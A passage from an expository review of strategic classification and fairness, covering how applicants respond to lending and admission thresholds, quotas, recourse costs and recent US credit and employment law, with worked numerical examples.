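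They then computed the best rules on real data, with assumed costs. In the Adult dataset, from the US census, they marked education, occupation and type of employer as the features worth improving, and split people by age, by country or by education. The loss of accuracy was largest for the education split, and it also shrank most slowly there as they relaxed the limit. When they also gave the groups different costs, accuracy for the age and country splits fell a lot under the strictest limits but recovered quickly as the limits loosened. Efthymiou and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces accuracy most when the groups differ in the very features that the outside body wants people to improve. On credit records from Taiwan, split by age, education and marital status, the bounds that take account of the allowed rules followed the actual losses closely, while the general bounds were far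 too pessimistic.

They did not split either dataset by sex or race. If their conclusion also holds for racial groups, a lender would have to give up the most to get equal effort between those groups in places where they differ most in schooling and occupation. Those are probably also the places where people most want the gap to close.

### Two people on either side of the bar

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that once people respond to a fixed bar, it is unfair between individuals as well as between groups. In the invented college example, admission is worth 1 unit of effort, the bar is 0.8, and raising a score by 0.1 takes someone in group A 0.25 units. A person who starts at 0.41 makes 0.975 units of effort and gets in. A person who starts at 0.39 would need 1.025 units, more than admission is worth, so they make no effort and the college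 rejects them. Their starting scores differ by only 0.02. Individual fairness limits how much outcomes may differ relative to the distance between two people, and the bar breaks any such limit for two people close enough together on either side of 0.4.

Their remedy is to draw the bar at random from a range. If the college draws it evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 and tells each applicant the result before they respond, the person at 0.39 gets in 45% of the time and the person at 0.41 gets in 55%. Zuo and Khalili prove that individual fairness holds, for both outcomes and the effort people make, as long as no part of the range is too likely. They find the most accurate lottery within that limit by dividing the range into narrow slices and solving a linear program for the probability of each slice.

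They tested this on simulated credit scores based on the distributions for Black and white Americans, and on records of 18,692 law students, to predict who would pass the bar exam. The costs of raising a score are their own assumptions. The unfairness ratio below is the largest difference in expected outcome between any two people, divided by the distance between them. The F1 score measures accuracy and has a maximum of 1.

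| | Fixed bar: unfairness ratio | Fixed bar: F1 score | Strictest lottery: unfairness ratio | Strictest lottery: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | 4.42 | 0.986 | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Law students | 3.16 | 0.680 | 0.18 | 0.545 |

The lottery barely lowered performance in lending but lowered it considerably for the law students, and it did not consistently narrow racial gaps. The gap in approval rates between Black and white borrowers stayed at about 36 points. Among law students, the racial gap was 44 points under the fixed bar, 48 under a mild lottery and 35 under the strictest one. To narrow such gaps, Zuo and Khalili limited demographic disparity and gave each race its own lottery. In lending, the strictest limit cut the gap from about 36 points to 5 but lowered the F1 score from 0.986 to 0.756. Two fixed bars, one for each race and chosen to narrow the gap, left it at about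 12 points with an F1 score of 0.857.

Lotteries also remove less unfairness than it seems from the applicant's side. The person at 0.41 wins a place worth 1 but spends effort worth 0.975 to get it, so they end up only 0.025 better off than the person at 0.39. The fixed bar is still harsh if we care about who gets the loan or the place in itself, or if applicants undervalue it. In the college example, the lottery doesn't change how hard each group works on average. Because scores are spread evenly, group A still raises its scores by an average of 0.08 and group B by 0.02.

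### The case for each side

One argument for rewarding equal effort equally is that a decision-maker can do it without knowing anyone's costs. Lenders don't observe childcare bills or tiring commutes, and a rule that compensates for a group's average cost will often compensate the wrong people. Suppose a man in A finds effort as hard as the typical member of B (c = 1.5), while a woman in B finds it as easy as the typical member of A (c = 1). Under the group-specific curves above, he ends up with 0.32 and she with 0.43. He could fairly complain that the lender penalizes him for his group.

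Efficiency is also an argument for a common slope. When everyone faces the same slope, each person stops at the point where one more unit of effort brings the same hardship, so the group reaches any total amount of effort with the least total hardship. The group-specific curves bring both A and B to an effort of 0.6, with an average hardship of 0.225. A common slope of 0.72 would bring A to 0.72 and B to 0.48, which is the same average effort, with an average hardship of 0.216. That is only 4% lower, and this calculation gives a unit of hardship equal weight whoever bears it.

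The case for compensation is that an equal slope turns an unequal start into an unequal result. If people in B find effort harder for reasons they didn't choose, then someone at 0.4 in B may have tried as hard as someone at 0.6 in A, and the two would be equal by Roemer's ranks. A lender who accepts 44% of applicants like the first and 56% of those like the second then rewards circumstance. Penn and Patty make the related point that when compliance is harder across the board for one group, giving the same decision the same consequences for both groups necessarily produces unequal compliance. They don't say that unequal stakes are the right remedy.

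A compromise is to compensate people for their effort costs. If the lender or a government pays a third of these costs for everyone with c = 1.5, in either group, they behave and fare like people with c = 1, making an effort of 0.6 under the original curve and ending up with 0.38. The subsidy is 0.09 each, and equal effort still earns equal treatment. This works only if someone can verify the cost, as with a childcare receipt, and Penn and Patty doubt that decision-makers often can. The institution must also keep its bar where it was, since Hu and colleagues found cases where a subsidy led the institution to raise its bar and left no candidate better off.

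Where costs can't be verified, raising B's stakes through better rewards seems better than giving B a steeper curve. Both bring B's effort to 0.6, but B's members end up better off with the rewards and worse off with the steeper curve. The lender pays for the rewards, and has little reason to offer them voluntarily.

### What US law allows

American law has moved sharply against group-specific rules, most clearly in credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars credit scoring systems from using any protected characteristic except age, which may not count against elderly applicants. This rules out a separate acceptance curve for women or for Black applicants.

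Special purpose credit programmes serve people whom ordinary lending standards leave out. For-profit lenders could previously reserve such a programme for one race or sex if members of that group would probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms. The new rule forbids these lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as religion, but must show that each borrower would be unable to get the loan otherwise because of that characteristic. The rule also drops worse terms as a ground for having a programme, so it rules out Penn and Patty's method of offering better terms to a group that already qualifies for loans.

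Lenders can still design programmes around need, for instance for people with little credit history, which is close to compensating people for their costs. They can also choose neutral criteria without having to defend unequal results, because the Bureau no longer recognises claims based on effects alone. The exception is a criterion that stands in for a protected characteristic and that the lender designed or applied to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that reweighted its features to narrow a racial gap in effort, in the manner of Efthymiou and colleagues, might therefore have to show that none of those features was such a stand-in.

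The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in the District of Columbia already sought to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). In August the Federal Housing Finance Agency, FHFA (2026), announced that it and six other agencies had withdrawn a 2022 joint statement on special purpose programmes, and warned lenders not to rely on it. The organisations behind the October lawsuit in Massachusetts argue that such programmes correct existing discrimination. In Rouzer's summary of their case, lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. If so, equal effort does not earn an equal reward, and the plaintiffs could defend targeted programmes without appealing to unequal costs.

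On 30 June, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination law Title VII, withdrew its 40-year-old guidelines on affirmative action (HR Dive, 2026). The EEOC relied partly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, which Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, describes as addressing how Title VII applies to all individuals, whatever their group. The law firm Littler notes that two older Supreme Court decisions still allow some voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances. But employers who adopt one can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

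The government has also turned against guidance on unequal results in hiring. The Justice Department accused the EEOC of using its guidelines to press employers into race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

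In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional. A university that wants to allow for the obstacles applicants have faced takes less legal risk if it considers those obstacles directly, such as a poor school or a job during term, and gives them the same weight for applicants of every race.

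## Quotas and equal-rate constraints: when they raise effort and when they lower it

Demographic parity requires a university to admit the same share of every group, which changes the admission standard each group faces, and so how much its members gain from effort. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) conclude in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* that demographic parity makes a disadvantaged group work harder, but Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, cited earlier, found that such a constraint can weaken that group's reason to improve. Both results are theorems, so any conflict between them must come from the situations they model.

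### A contest for a fixed number of places

Emelianov and colleagues treat selection as a contest. A university fills a fixed share of places with the applicants it judges best, so one person's effort makes admission harder for everyone else. An applicant who makes effort m pays a cost of Cm²/2, where C may differ between groups, and ends up with a quality that averages m but depends partly on luck. The university estimates each applicant's quality from noisy evidence and admits those whose estimate reaches a bar θ. A place is worth S, and the applicant chooses m to maximise

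payoff = S × Φ((m − θ)/σ) − Cm²/2

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the distance between a person's effort and the bar, θ, into a chance of admission. σ measures how widely the university's estimates of a person's effort scatter around the true value. The bar settles at the level that the right number of people clear, so the university does not choose it directly.

If σ is small, anyone who wants a place has to make an effort of about θ, at a cost of Cθ²/2. This pays only while the cost stays below S, so people stop trying when the bar passes

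dropout threshold ≈ √(2S/C)

Suppose a place is worth 50, and C is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The dropout thresholds are then √100 = 10 for group A and √50 ≈ 7.1 for group B.

| Bar | Best effort in A | Best effort in B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

Effort rises with the bar until people give up, and then it drops sharply. The formula is an approximation that becomes more accurate as S grows. Luck makes people give up at a lower bar. With σ = 1, the thresholds in this example fall to about 8.2 and 5.5. Someone in A who faces a bar of 8.2 would aim for 9.4 and still have an 11% chance of missing it.

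Now suppose that A and B each supply half the applicants and the university has room for 20% of them. At a bar of 8 everyone in A would get in, which is far too many, so the bar rises to 10, where members of A no longer mind whether they try or not. Two in five of them make an effort of 10 and take all the places. Nobody in B tries. (In the exact version B's effort is slightly above zero.)

Demographic parity splits this into two contests, with places for 20% of each group. Each group's bar settles at its own dropout threshold, and one in five of its members tries. B's average effort rises from 0 to 1.4, while A's falls from 4 to 2. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, for large rewards, B's average effort under demographic parity is √(C_A/C_B) times A's, or 71% here. Without the constraint, that ratio can fall to zero, as it does in this example.

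The effect on A depends on how many places there are and how large A is:

| Share admitted | A's share of applicants | Average effort in A | Average effort in B | Average effort of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 4 → 2 | 0 → 1.4 | 10 → 8.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 7.1 → 6 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 8.0 |
| 80% | 30% | 7.1 → 8 | 5.1 → 5.7 | 7.1 → 8.0 |

When group A is too small to fill the places, the university also needs some of group B, so without a quota the admission bar is B's dropout threshold of 7.1, which members of A clear easily. A quota makes members of A compete with one another, which raises their bar to 10 and gives the university a better intake. When the university admits 80%, even A's average effort rises. When A can fill the places alone, the quota lowers the quality of the intake, though never by more than half if A is the majority and the reward is large.

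More effort does not make anyone in this example better off. At their own dropout threshold, people spend effort worth 50 to win a place worth 50, so members of B end up with about zero, with or without the quota. In the lower two rows, members of A each gain 25 without the quota (a place worth 50, less effort worth 25) and about zero with it, so the quota equalises the groups' payoffs by removing A's advantage. This result depends on everyone in a group having the same cost, so that nobody has an edge over the rest of their group.

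Noise matters much less here than the cost of effort. If costs are equal, the group with noisier scores works harder, the reverse of the result in Lundberg and Startz's pay model. Emelianov and colleagues assume that the university can observe effort and relies on it more when scores are less reliable. Luck then matters less for the noisier group, so its members can tolerate a slightly higher bar. If the university can't observe effort, the result reverses, and the noisier group gives up first.

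The cliff also disappears when the stakes are low. When S is below about 4.1 × C × σ², effort changes smoothly with the bar, and the noisier group gets fewer places if places are scarce enough. In simulations with rewards of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the results at 100 were close to those for very large rewards.

The effect on effort also depends on the form of the help. Emelianov and colleagues contrast their result with a two-person contest that the economists Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt analysed in 1992. Adding bonus points to the disadvantaged contestant's score raised that person's chance of winning but lowered both contestants' effort. A bonus can settle the result in advance, whereas separate contests keep people competing with others like themselves.

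### Applicants who start from different levels

Real applicants differ within groups as well as between them. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models a school that ranks applicants by a score and has a fixed number of places. The score is the product of skill, the effect of effort, and an environment factor that is lower for the disadvantaged group, for instance because its schools have less money. Each admitted applicant makes just enough effort to keep those ranked below from overtaking them. If everyone had the same environment, this effort would not change the ranking.

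The following figures use the formulas Liu and colleagues chose for their illustration. The effect of effort is the square root of effort, and the cost of effort is its square. Groups A and B are the same size, and skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each. The environment factor is 1 in A and 0.8 in B, and a place is worth 1. The quota row treats each group as a separate contest.

| Rule (20% of all applicants get in) | Admitted, A and B | Average effort, A and B | Payoff of the most skilled person, A and B | Average score of those admitted |
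|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 29%, 11% | 0.21, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Draw lots among the top 40% | 23%, 17% | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Top 20% of each group | 20%, 20% | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Draw lots among everyone | 20%, 20% | 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 |

Under open competition, B's average effort is half of A's because so many people in B don't try, but B's most skilled member works 56% harder than A's most skilled member to get the same place. Liu and colleagues prove that a higher cut-off widens the welfare gap between equally skilled people who both have a chance of admission. For a large class of skill distributions, it also never raises the share of B that gets in, and usually lowers it.

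Their remedy is to add chance, which requires no knowledge of anyone's background. In the example, a lottery among the top 40% raises B's effort by more than half and nearly closes the gap between the two groups' most skilled members. It also cuts the average score of those admitted from 0.71 to 0.45, so a school that cares only about that score would reject the lottery. The quota doesn't lower the average score in this example, because A's best applicants now compete with each other, but it requires the school to use group membership.

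With these formulas, a group's average effort equals the share admitted multiplied by the share rejected, so it is greatest when half of the group is admitted. A quota that raises B's admission rate from 11% to 20% raises its effort from 0.10 to 0.16, but a quota that raised the rate from 60% to 80% would lower its effort from 0.24 to 0.16. Emelianov and colleagues find that a quota always raises the disadvantaged group's effort, but that result relies on all members of a group being alike. When they differ, a generous quota can make the most skilled so sure of admission that they put in less effort.

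### When a lower bar weakens the reason to improve

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a firm accepts everyone who reaches its bar, so people don't compete for places. The firm gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one. Improvement always makes an unqualified person qualified.

If improving takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, people respond as in the earlier example with bars at 60 and 65. Those just below the bar game the rule, those further down improve, and the rest do nothing. The distances below the bar at which people game or improve stay the same when the bar moves, so the band of improvers moves with it. More people improve as the band moves into the crowded part of the scale, and fewer improve as it moves out.

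A firm that wants equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates usually raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B. Corollary 9 of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh applies when the old and new thresholds both lie on the rising side of this curve. Improvement then falls in B and rises in A, while gaming by unqualified people rises in B and falls in A. The proof also assumes that the score distributions are symmetric and overlap only partly, and that everyone responds in the same general pattern.

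They tested the result on simulated borrowers drawn from FICO credit score data, in which 34% of Black and 76% of white borrowers were good risks. Both groups had the same options. Gaming, such as paying to be listed on a stranger's old credit account, cost 0.2 of the value of acceptance and added 0.07 to 0.45 to a score between 0 and 1. Improvement cost 0.3 and added 0.45 to 0.85 for an unqualified person. From these figures one can work out that an unqualified person will improve if they start between about 0.12 and 0.71 below the bar, and game if they are closer. The bars below are invented:

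| Starting score | Bar at 0.5 | Bar at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Improve | Improve |
| 0.33 | Improve | Game |
| 0.45 | Game | Accepted without doing anything |

Lowering the bar leads the person at 0.33 to switch from improving to gaming and gives nobody a new reason to improve. In the experiment, a firm that ignored these responses ended up with fewer qualified Black borrowers under either constraint than with no constraint. Demographic parity required a much larger cut in the Black borrowers' bar. With all four racial groups in the data, the firm seemed to satisfy equal opportunity on the original scores, but the true positive rates differed again once people had responded.

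A firm that anticipated the responses, and so started from stricter bars, hardly changed them to satisfy the constraint, lowering the Black borrowers' bar only slightly. So many people improved that nearly everyone in all four groups became qualified, and acceptance rates were almost equal. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh describe this as improving fairness "for free".

That outcome depends heavily on the set-up, where improvement always makes someone creditworthy and costs less than a third of what a loan is worth. With the cost of improvement raised to 0.9 and the cost of gaming lowered to 0.1, nobody improved. The anticipating firm then had to lower the bar for Black borrowers substantially, which increased gaming among the unqualified, and its profit fell. Corollary 9 also applies to a firm that anticipates responses, so foresight limits the damage only by keeping the change in the bar small.

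### Does the shape of the response reconcile them?

In the contest model, a person's effort rises with the bar until the dropout threshold, where it collapses. In the lending model, improvement also rises with the bar at first, then declines as more people find the bar out of reach. Lowering the bar for a group therefore raises effort if most of its members have given up, and lowers effort if most of them would have cleared the old bar by trying.

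Costs that vary within a group turn the cliff into a slope. Suppose S is still 50, luck plays no part, and C runs evenly from 1 to 4 within group B:

| Bar for B | Share who try | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 59% | 3.6 |
| 7 | 35% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 19% | 1.5 |

Lowering B's bar from 8 to 6 more than doubles its effort, but lowering it from 5 to 4 cuts its effort by a fifth. A lower bar would probably raise B's effort at a university where almost nobody from B applies. It would probably reduce B's effort at a lender whose applicants from B mostly get loans after some work on their credit records.

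With the figures Alhanouti and Naghizadeh chose, their borrowers fall firmly in the second case. People give up only if they are more than 0.71 below the bar, and nobody can be that far below a bar of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they cite evidence that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score. If their scale stands for the usual FICO range of 300 to 850, that is a gain of 0.08 to 0.15, not 0.45 to 0.85. If both kinds of gain shrank in proportion, only people between about 0.02 and 0.13 below the bar would have a reason to improve, so with a bar of 0.5, everyone under 0.37 would do nothing. Lowering the bar for Black borrowers would then raise improvement if more unqualified people are just below the new bar than just below the old one, which seems likely for a group with many low scores.

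The paper's appendix supports this. When some assumptions are relaxed and most of a group is unqualified, a firm that anticipates how people will respond raises its bar so high to stop gaming that fewer unqualified people improve than under a firm without foresight. The bar is then above the level at which the most people improve, so lowering it would help.

The curve is only part of the explanation, though. When the university in the contest above admits 60% or 80% of applicants, B's bar is 7.1 with or without the quota, yet the quota still raises B's effort. It opens more places to B at that bar, and competition for them keeps the bar from falling. When a lender lowers its bar and accepts everyone who clears it, applicants don't compete for places, so the bar stays low and people can clear it with little effort. Quotas on a fixed number of places are therefore more likely to raise a disadvantaged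 group's effort than equal-rate rules for loans, where the number of approvals can grow.

The papers' models also differ. All effort in the contest adds to a person's quality, so a quota there can't push anyone into gaming. Higher costs hold B back in the contest, but the two groups of borrowers face equal costs and differ only in their starting scores. Neither paper uses data from a real quota or includes employers' beliefs about a group. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that such beliefs can make quotas backfire over several rounds.

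### Constraints that change who games

Gaming, like effort, first rises and then falls as the bar for acceptance goes up. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) models people who can copy the features of someone qualified, for example by paying a stand-in to sit an exam. This raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. The difference between those rates is also the incentive for honest effort in models where effort is a yes-or-no choice, so a rule that separates qualified people from unqualified ones well rewards both honest effort and successful fraud.

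Suppose scores average 0 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the cost of cheating runs evenly from nothing up to the full value of acceptance. The share who cheat then equals the difference between the rates:

| Bar | Qualified people accepted | Honest unqualified people accepted | Unqualified people who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 48% |
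| 1 | 84% | 16% | 68% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 16% |

If a fairness constraint lowers a group's bar from 3 to 2, cheating in that group triples, but if it lowers the bar from 1 to 0, cheating falls by 20 points. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues find that fairness constraints encourage cheating under some conditions and discourage it under others.

A decision-maker who expects cheating always moves the bar in the direction that reduces it. The bar goes down for a group in which accepting everyone would be profitable and up for one in which accepting everyone would lose money. If A is the first kind of group and B the second, this can widen the gap in acceptance between them. Zhang and colleagues also show that a decision-maker who doesn't expect cheating can sometimes earn more with a fairness constraint than without one, because the constraint happens to move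 the bars in the direction that reduces cheating.

The rules compared so far allow a separate bar for each group. A lender that must use one bar can still narrow the gap in acceptance rates by moving it, usually by raising it. But this can make decisions less fair when applicants game their scores. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) prove in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that, for rules that use a single score and under mild conditions on how the groups' scores differ, the adjusted rule becomes less fair than the ordinary one for some range of gaming ability if and only if its bar is higher.

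Suppose scores average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and the lender raises its cutoff from 60 to 70 to bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together. Suppose also that everyone can add up to 15 points by gaming the score, and does so if it gets them accepted.

| | Bar at 60 | Bar at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in acceptance if nobody responds | 34 points | 14 points |
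| Gap in acceptance after gaming | 24 points | 38 points |
| Share of A who game | 43% | 53% |
| Share of B who game | 53% | 29% |

Gaming has the same effect on acceptance as lowering the bar by 15 points. A bar of 60 then works like a bar of 45, which most people in both groups clear, and a bar of 70 works like a bar of 55, where the two groups differ most. The higher bar shut out many members of A who were close enough to get back in by gaming, but most of B was too far below it to try. The constraint was meant to help B, but it reduces B's effort because it sets the bar too high, whereas the constraint in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's lending model reduces effort by setting the bar too low.

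Estornell and colleagues looked for this reversal in data on reoffending, law students and crime in US communities, with groups defined by race. It was common in the law school and crime data across several learning methods and definitions of fairness. In the reoffending data it was rare when the model used many features, partly because the most predictive features were less closely tied to race. The researchers made assumptions about how much people could change their scores, so the experiments show that the reversal is possible with realistic data but not how often it happens.

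A decision-maker can sometimes reduce gaming and unfairness together by changing the weights in its own objective. Xie, Zuo and colleagues prove this in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), using a model where unqualified people may either imitate qualified ones or improve. The right change depends on the situation, and in one case it differs between the groups, so the decision-maker again needs to know which side of the curve each group is on.

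*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes a dilemma about whether to publish a fairness constraint. Publishing it lets the advantaged group exploit it, which widens the gap as in the reversal above, while keeping it private leads the decision-maker to reject qualified people. Qualified people who don't know that the threshold has changed have no reason to make the extra effort that would now get them accepted.

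## Recourse: how far people must go and what they know about the rule

Whether rejected applicants try again depends on what they would have to change and how hard that would be. Their recourse is the set of changes that would reverse the decision, and the cost of recourse is the effort required for the easiest of those changes. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) shows how to calculate this cost for rules that add up weighted features.

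Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

2 × income + savings ≥ 16

with income in tens of thousands of dollars and savings in thousands. A woman who earns $50,000 and has saved $2,000 scores 12, so she is 4 points short. Suppose also that raising her income by $10,000 takes her 5 units of effort, and saving another $1,000 takes 2. She can get the loan by earning $20,000 more, which takes 10 units, or by saving $4,000 more, which takes 8. Any mixture takes between 8 and 10, so her cost of recourse is 8.

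Real rules also use features that people can't change, such as age, or can change in only one direction, such as having a PhD. Ustun and colleagues' method excludes impossible changes, then finds the easiest remaining change that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. A rule gives everyone recourse if it uses only features people can change and doesn't reject everybody. Publishing the rule doesn't guarantee recourse, because an applicant may see exactly why the lender refused them and still be unable to do anything about it.

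Since nobody records effort, Ustun and colleagues measure it by how far a person must move in percentiles. If an extra $20,000 would move the woman from the 45th to the 65th percentile of income, that change counts as 0.20. Their audits measure the difficulty of recourse by the largest percentile shift a person must make in any one feature.

In one audit, Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a model on 30,000 credit card records, varying how strongly the training favoured using few features. The versions were about equally accurate, but the median effort needed for recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse entirely. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording recent defaults instead.

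Another audit compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained only on people 35 and older. Both approved 10% of people, but the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In an audit of 1,000 German loan records, the cost of recourse differed between men and women with roughly the same predicted risk, even though the model did not use sex.

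US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, and Ustun and colleagues propose adding a list of changes that would get them approved. Such a list may not encourage applicants to become more creditworthy. One 28-year-old's list included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, and some German applicants could improve their chances by getting a telephone. An auditor can check for this by comparing the easiest way to get approved with the easiest way that uses only features that make people more creditworthy.

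### Comparing recourse across groups

Nguyen and colleagues sort the group measures into those that fix the outcome and compare the effort each group needs to reach it, and those that fix the effort and compare the groups' outcomes.

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, hold the outcome fixed and compare how far rejected members of each group are, on average, from being accepted. They penalise the model during training for any difference between groups. They change the rule and not just the advice, because an applicant given harder advice for the sake of equality could still take the easier route. With one family of models on four datasets, this cut the difference by 51% to 100% on the training data but by only 0% to 55% on new people. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1%. They assumed that every feature was equally hard to change.

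The average distance to the bar among rejected people can also mislead. If two members of a group score 55 and 20 and a lender's bar is 60, they are 5 and 40 points short, or 22.5 on average. If the lender lowers the bar to 55, it accepts the first and leaves the second 35 points short. The average among the group's rejected members rises from 22.5 to 35, although nobody is further from a loan.

*Fairness through Equality of Effort* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses records of decisions to estimate, for instance, what credit score gives women with similar profiles an 80% chance of approval, and what score gives similar men the same chance. If the scores are 670 for women and 640 for men, women need 30 more points. The paper averages this difference over a range of approval chances. Its measure doesn't account for how hard the points are to earn.

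Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, extend the idea to several features, each with its own cost. They also report the share of each group with no recourse at all, which average costs do not show. In simulated data, the disadvantaged group's average cost was about twice the other group's when group membership strongly affected one feature, and the costs were equal when membership had no effect.

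Changing one feature often changes others. von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a rise in income will probably raise savings too. Suppose each extra $10,000 that the woman in the example earns also adds $1,000 to her savings without further effort. It then adds 3 points to her score instead of 2, so she needs only about $13,300 more income. Earning that takes 6.7 units of effort, which is now easier than saving $4,000. A man with the same record who sends his spare income to relatives still needs 8 units of effort, although he is equally far from the bar.

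Recourse can differ between groups even when approval rates are equal and every decision is correct. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' example, incomes in two groups follow bell curves centred on the cut-off for a credit card, but one curve is twice as wide. Half of each group gets the card, and demographic parity and equalised odds both hold. The average rejected person is 0.8 units of income below the cut-off in the group with the narrower curve and 1.6 units below it in the other.

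Von Kügelgen and colleagues also define a rule as fair to an individual if that person's cost of recourse would be the same had they belonged to another group. In their simulations, a rule could guarantee this by using only features that group membership doesn't influence, but that cut accuracy in the linear tests from 86–90% to about 66%. Accuracy didn't fall when the rule also used the part of each remaining feature that group membership doesn't explain, but the researchers could supply that part only because they had generated the data. The guarantee fails if the same change is harder for one group, for example because custom or law keeps its members out of certain jobs. The researchers therefore suggest that it may be better to change people's circumstances, with subsidies or tax breaks, than to constrain the rule.

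*Equal Improvability* (2022) instead fixes the amount of effort and requires that the same share of rejected people in each group could get accepted by making that effort. The measure counts only changes to features that affect a person's true qualification, so it excludes gaming. Suppose a lender rejects 20 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, and that with the set effort, 10 of those rejected in A and 30 in B could get approved. Equal improvability holds because that is half of the rejected people in each group, even though B has three times as many rejections.

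The paper tested the idea on records of 195,665 people in California, using a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The test assumed that people could raise their education by up to three levels. Under an ordinary model, the share of rejected men or women who could get accepted this way differed from the overall share by as much as 3.1 percentage points. Training for equal improvability cut this gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 points and raised the error rate from 18.4% to between 19.3% and 20%.

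### Effort as a change of rank

All of these measures need a way to price a change. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, take theirs from Roemer's work on equal opportunity. They set the effort of moving from one value to another equal to the share of one's own group that one would overtake:

effort = rank of new value in own group − rank of old value in own group

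Suppose a student wants to go from 5 hours of study a week to 8. If 30% of girls study 5 hours or less and 50% study 8 or less, the change takes a girl 0.20 units of effort. If the figures for boys are 60% and 90%, it takes a boy 0.30. Heidari and colleagues average this effort over all the features in the model, counting unchanged features as zero.

One argument is that if most people in a group have reached a value, it can't be very hard for the others to reach. But a change can also be rare because it has never been rewarded. If employers have never rewarded women in some trade for holding a licence, few will hold one, and a woman who does will rank high among women however easy the course is.

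A person's payoff is the reward, meaning the rise in what the model predicts for them, minus the effort. Heidari and colleagues then define three kinds of effort unfairness between groups:

| Kind of unfairness | Held fixed | Compared across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-effort | The most effort a person will make | Average reward they can gain |
| Threshold-reward | The reward a person wants | Average effort they need |
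| Effort-reward | Nothing | Average of the best payoff they can reach |

They tested these measures on 649 students at two Portuguese schools, with models that predicted each student's final grade on a scale from 0 to 20. The bounded-effort and threshold-reward results depended on the level of effort or reward they fixed. The same linear model came out unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward they chose. An auditor who wanted a favourable result could pick the level that gave one. The effort-reward measure has no such level to choose, and it is the closest to an incentive because it weighs people's reward against the effort they must make.

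Heidari and colleagues also compared two models that were each wrong by about 2 grade points on average. The first used only features that students could change. The second added fixed ones, such as their parents' education, and gave study time only a quarter of the weight that the first did, so students had far less reason to study. Effort-reward unfairness between the sexes was 0.04 for the first model and 0.53 for the second, but the two scored almost the same on standard fairness measures.

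Heidari and colleagues simulated students who don't know the rule but can see how it treats others. Each student finds the person in the data whose features would bring the student the best payoff, and copies that person if the payoff is positive. Because effort depends on rank within one's own group, students mostly copy people whose achievements are common in the student's own group. The researchers then measured how separate the sexes had become, using indices that sociologists developed for residential segregation. These measure how unevenly women are spread among clusters of similar students, how many women the model places above the average grade, and how closely women group together.

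Women and men became more different under some models and more alike under others. When the researchers added a fairness constraint to a linear model, a mild one reduced the clustering of women, but a strong one left them more clustered than at the start. They explain that raising some women's predicted grades gives those women less reason to change, but also makes them successful examples for other women to copy. Which effect is stronger depends on the data, and the simulation covers a single round of copying that no one has checked against real students. Greater separation also need not mean lower effort, since women and men may choose to specialise in different things.

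### Why equal distance is not equal incentive

Equal recourse may not give groups an equal reason to try. Suppose the rejected members of groups A and B are 10 points short on average, and each point takes everyone one unit of effort. Everyone rejected in A needs 10 units of effort to qualify, while half of those rejected in B need 2 and the other half need 18.

| What the loan is worth | Share of A who try | Share of B who try | Average effort in A | Average effort in B |
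|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 12 units | 100% | 50% | 10 | 1 |
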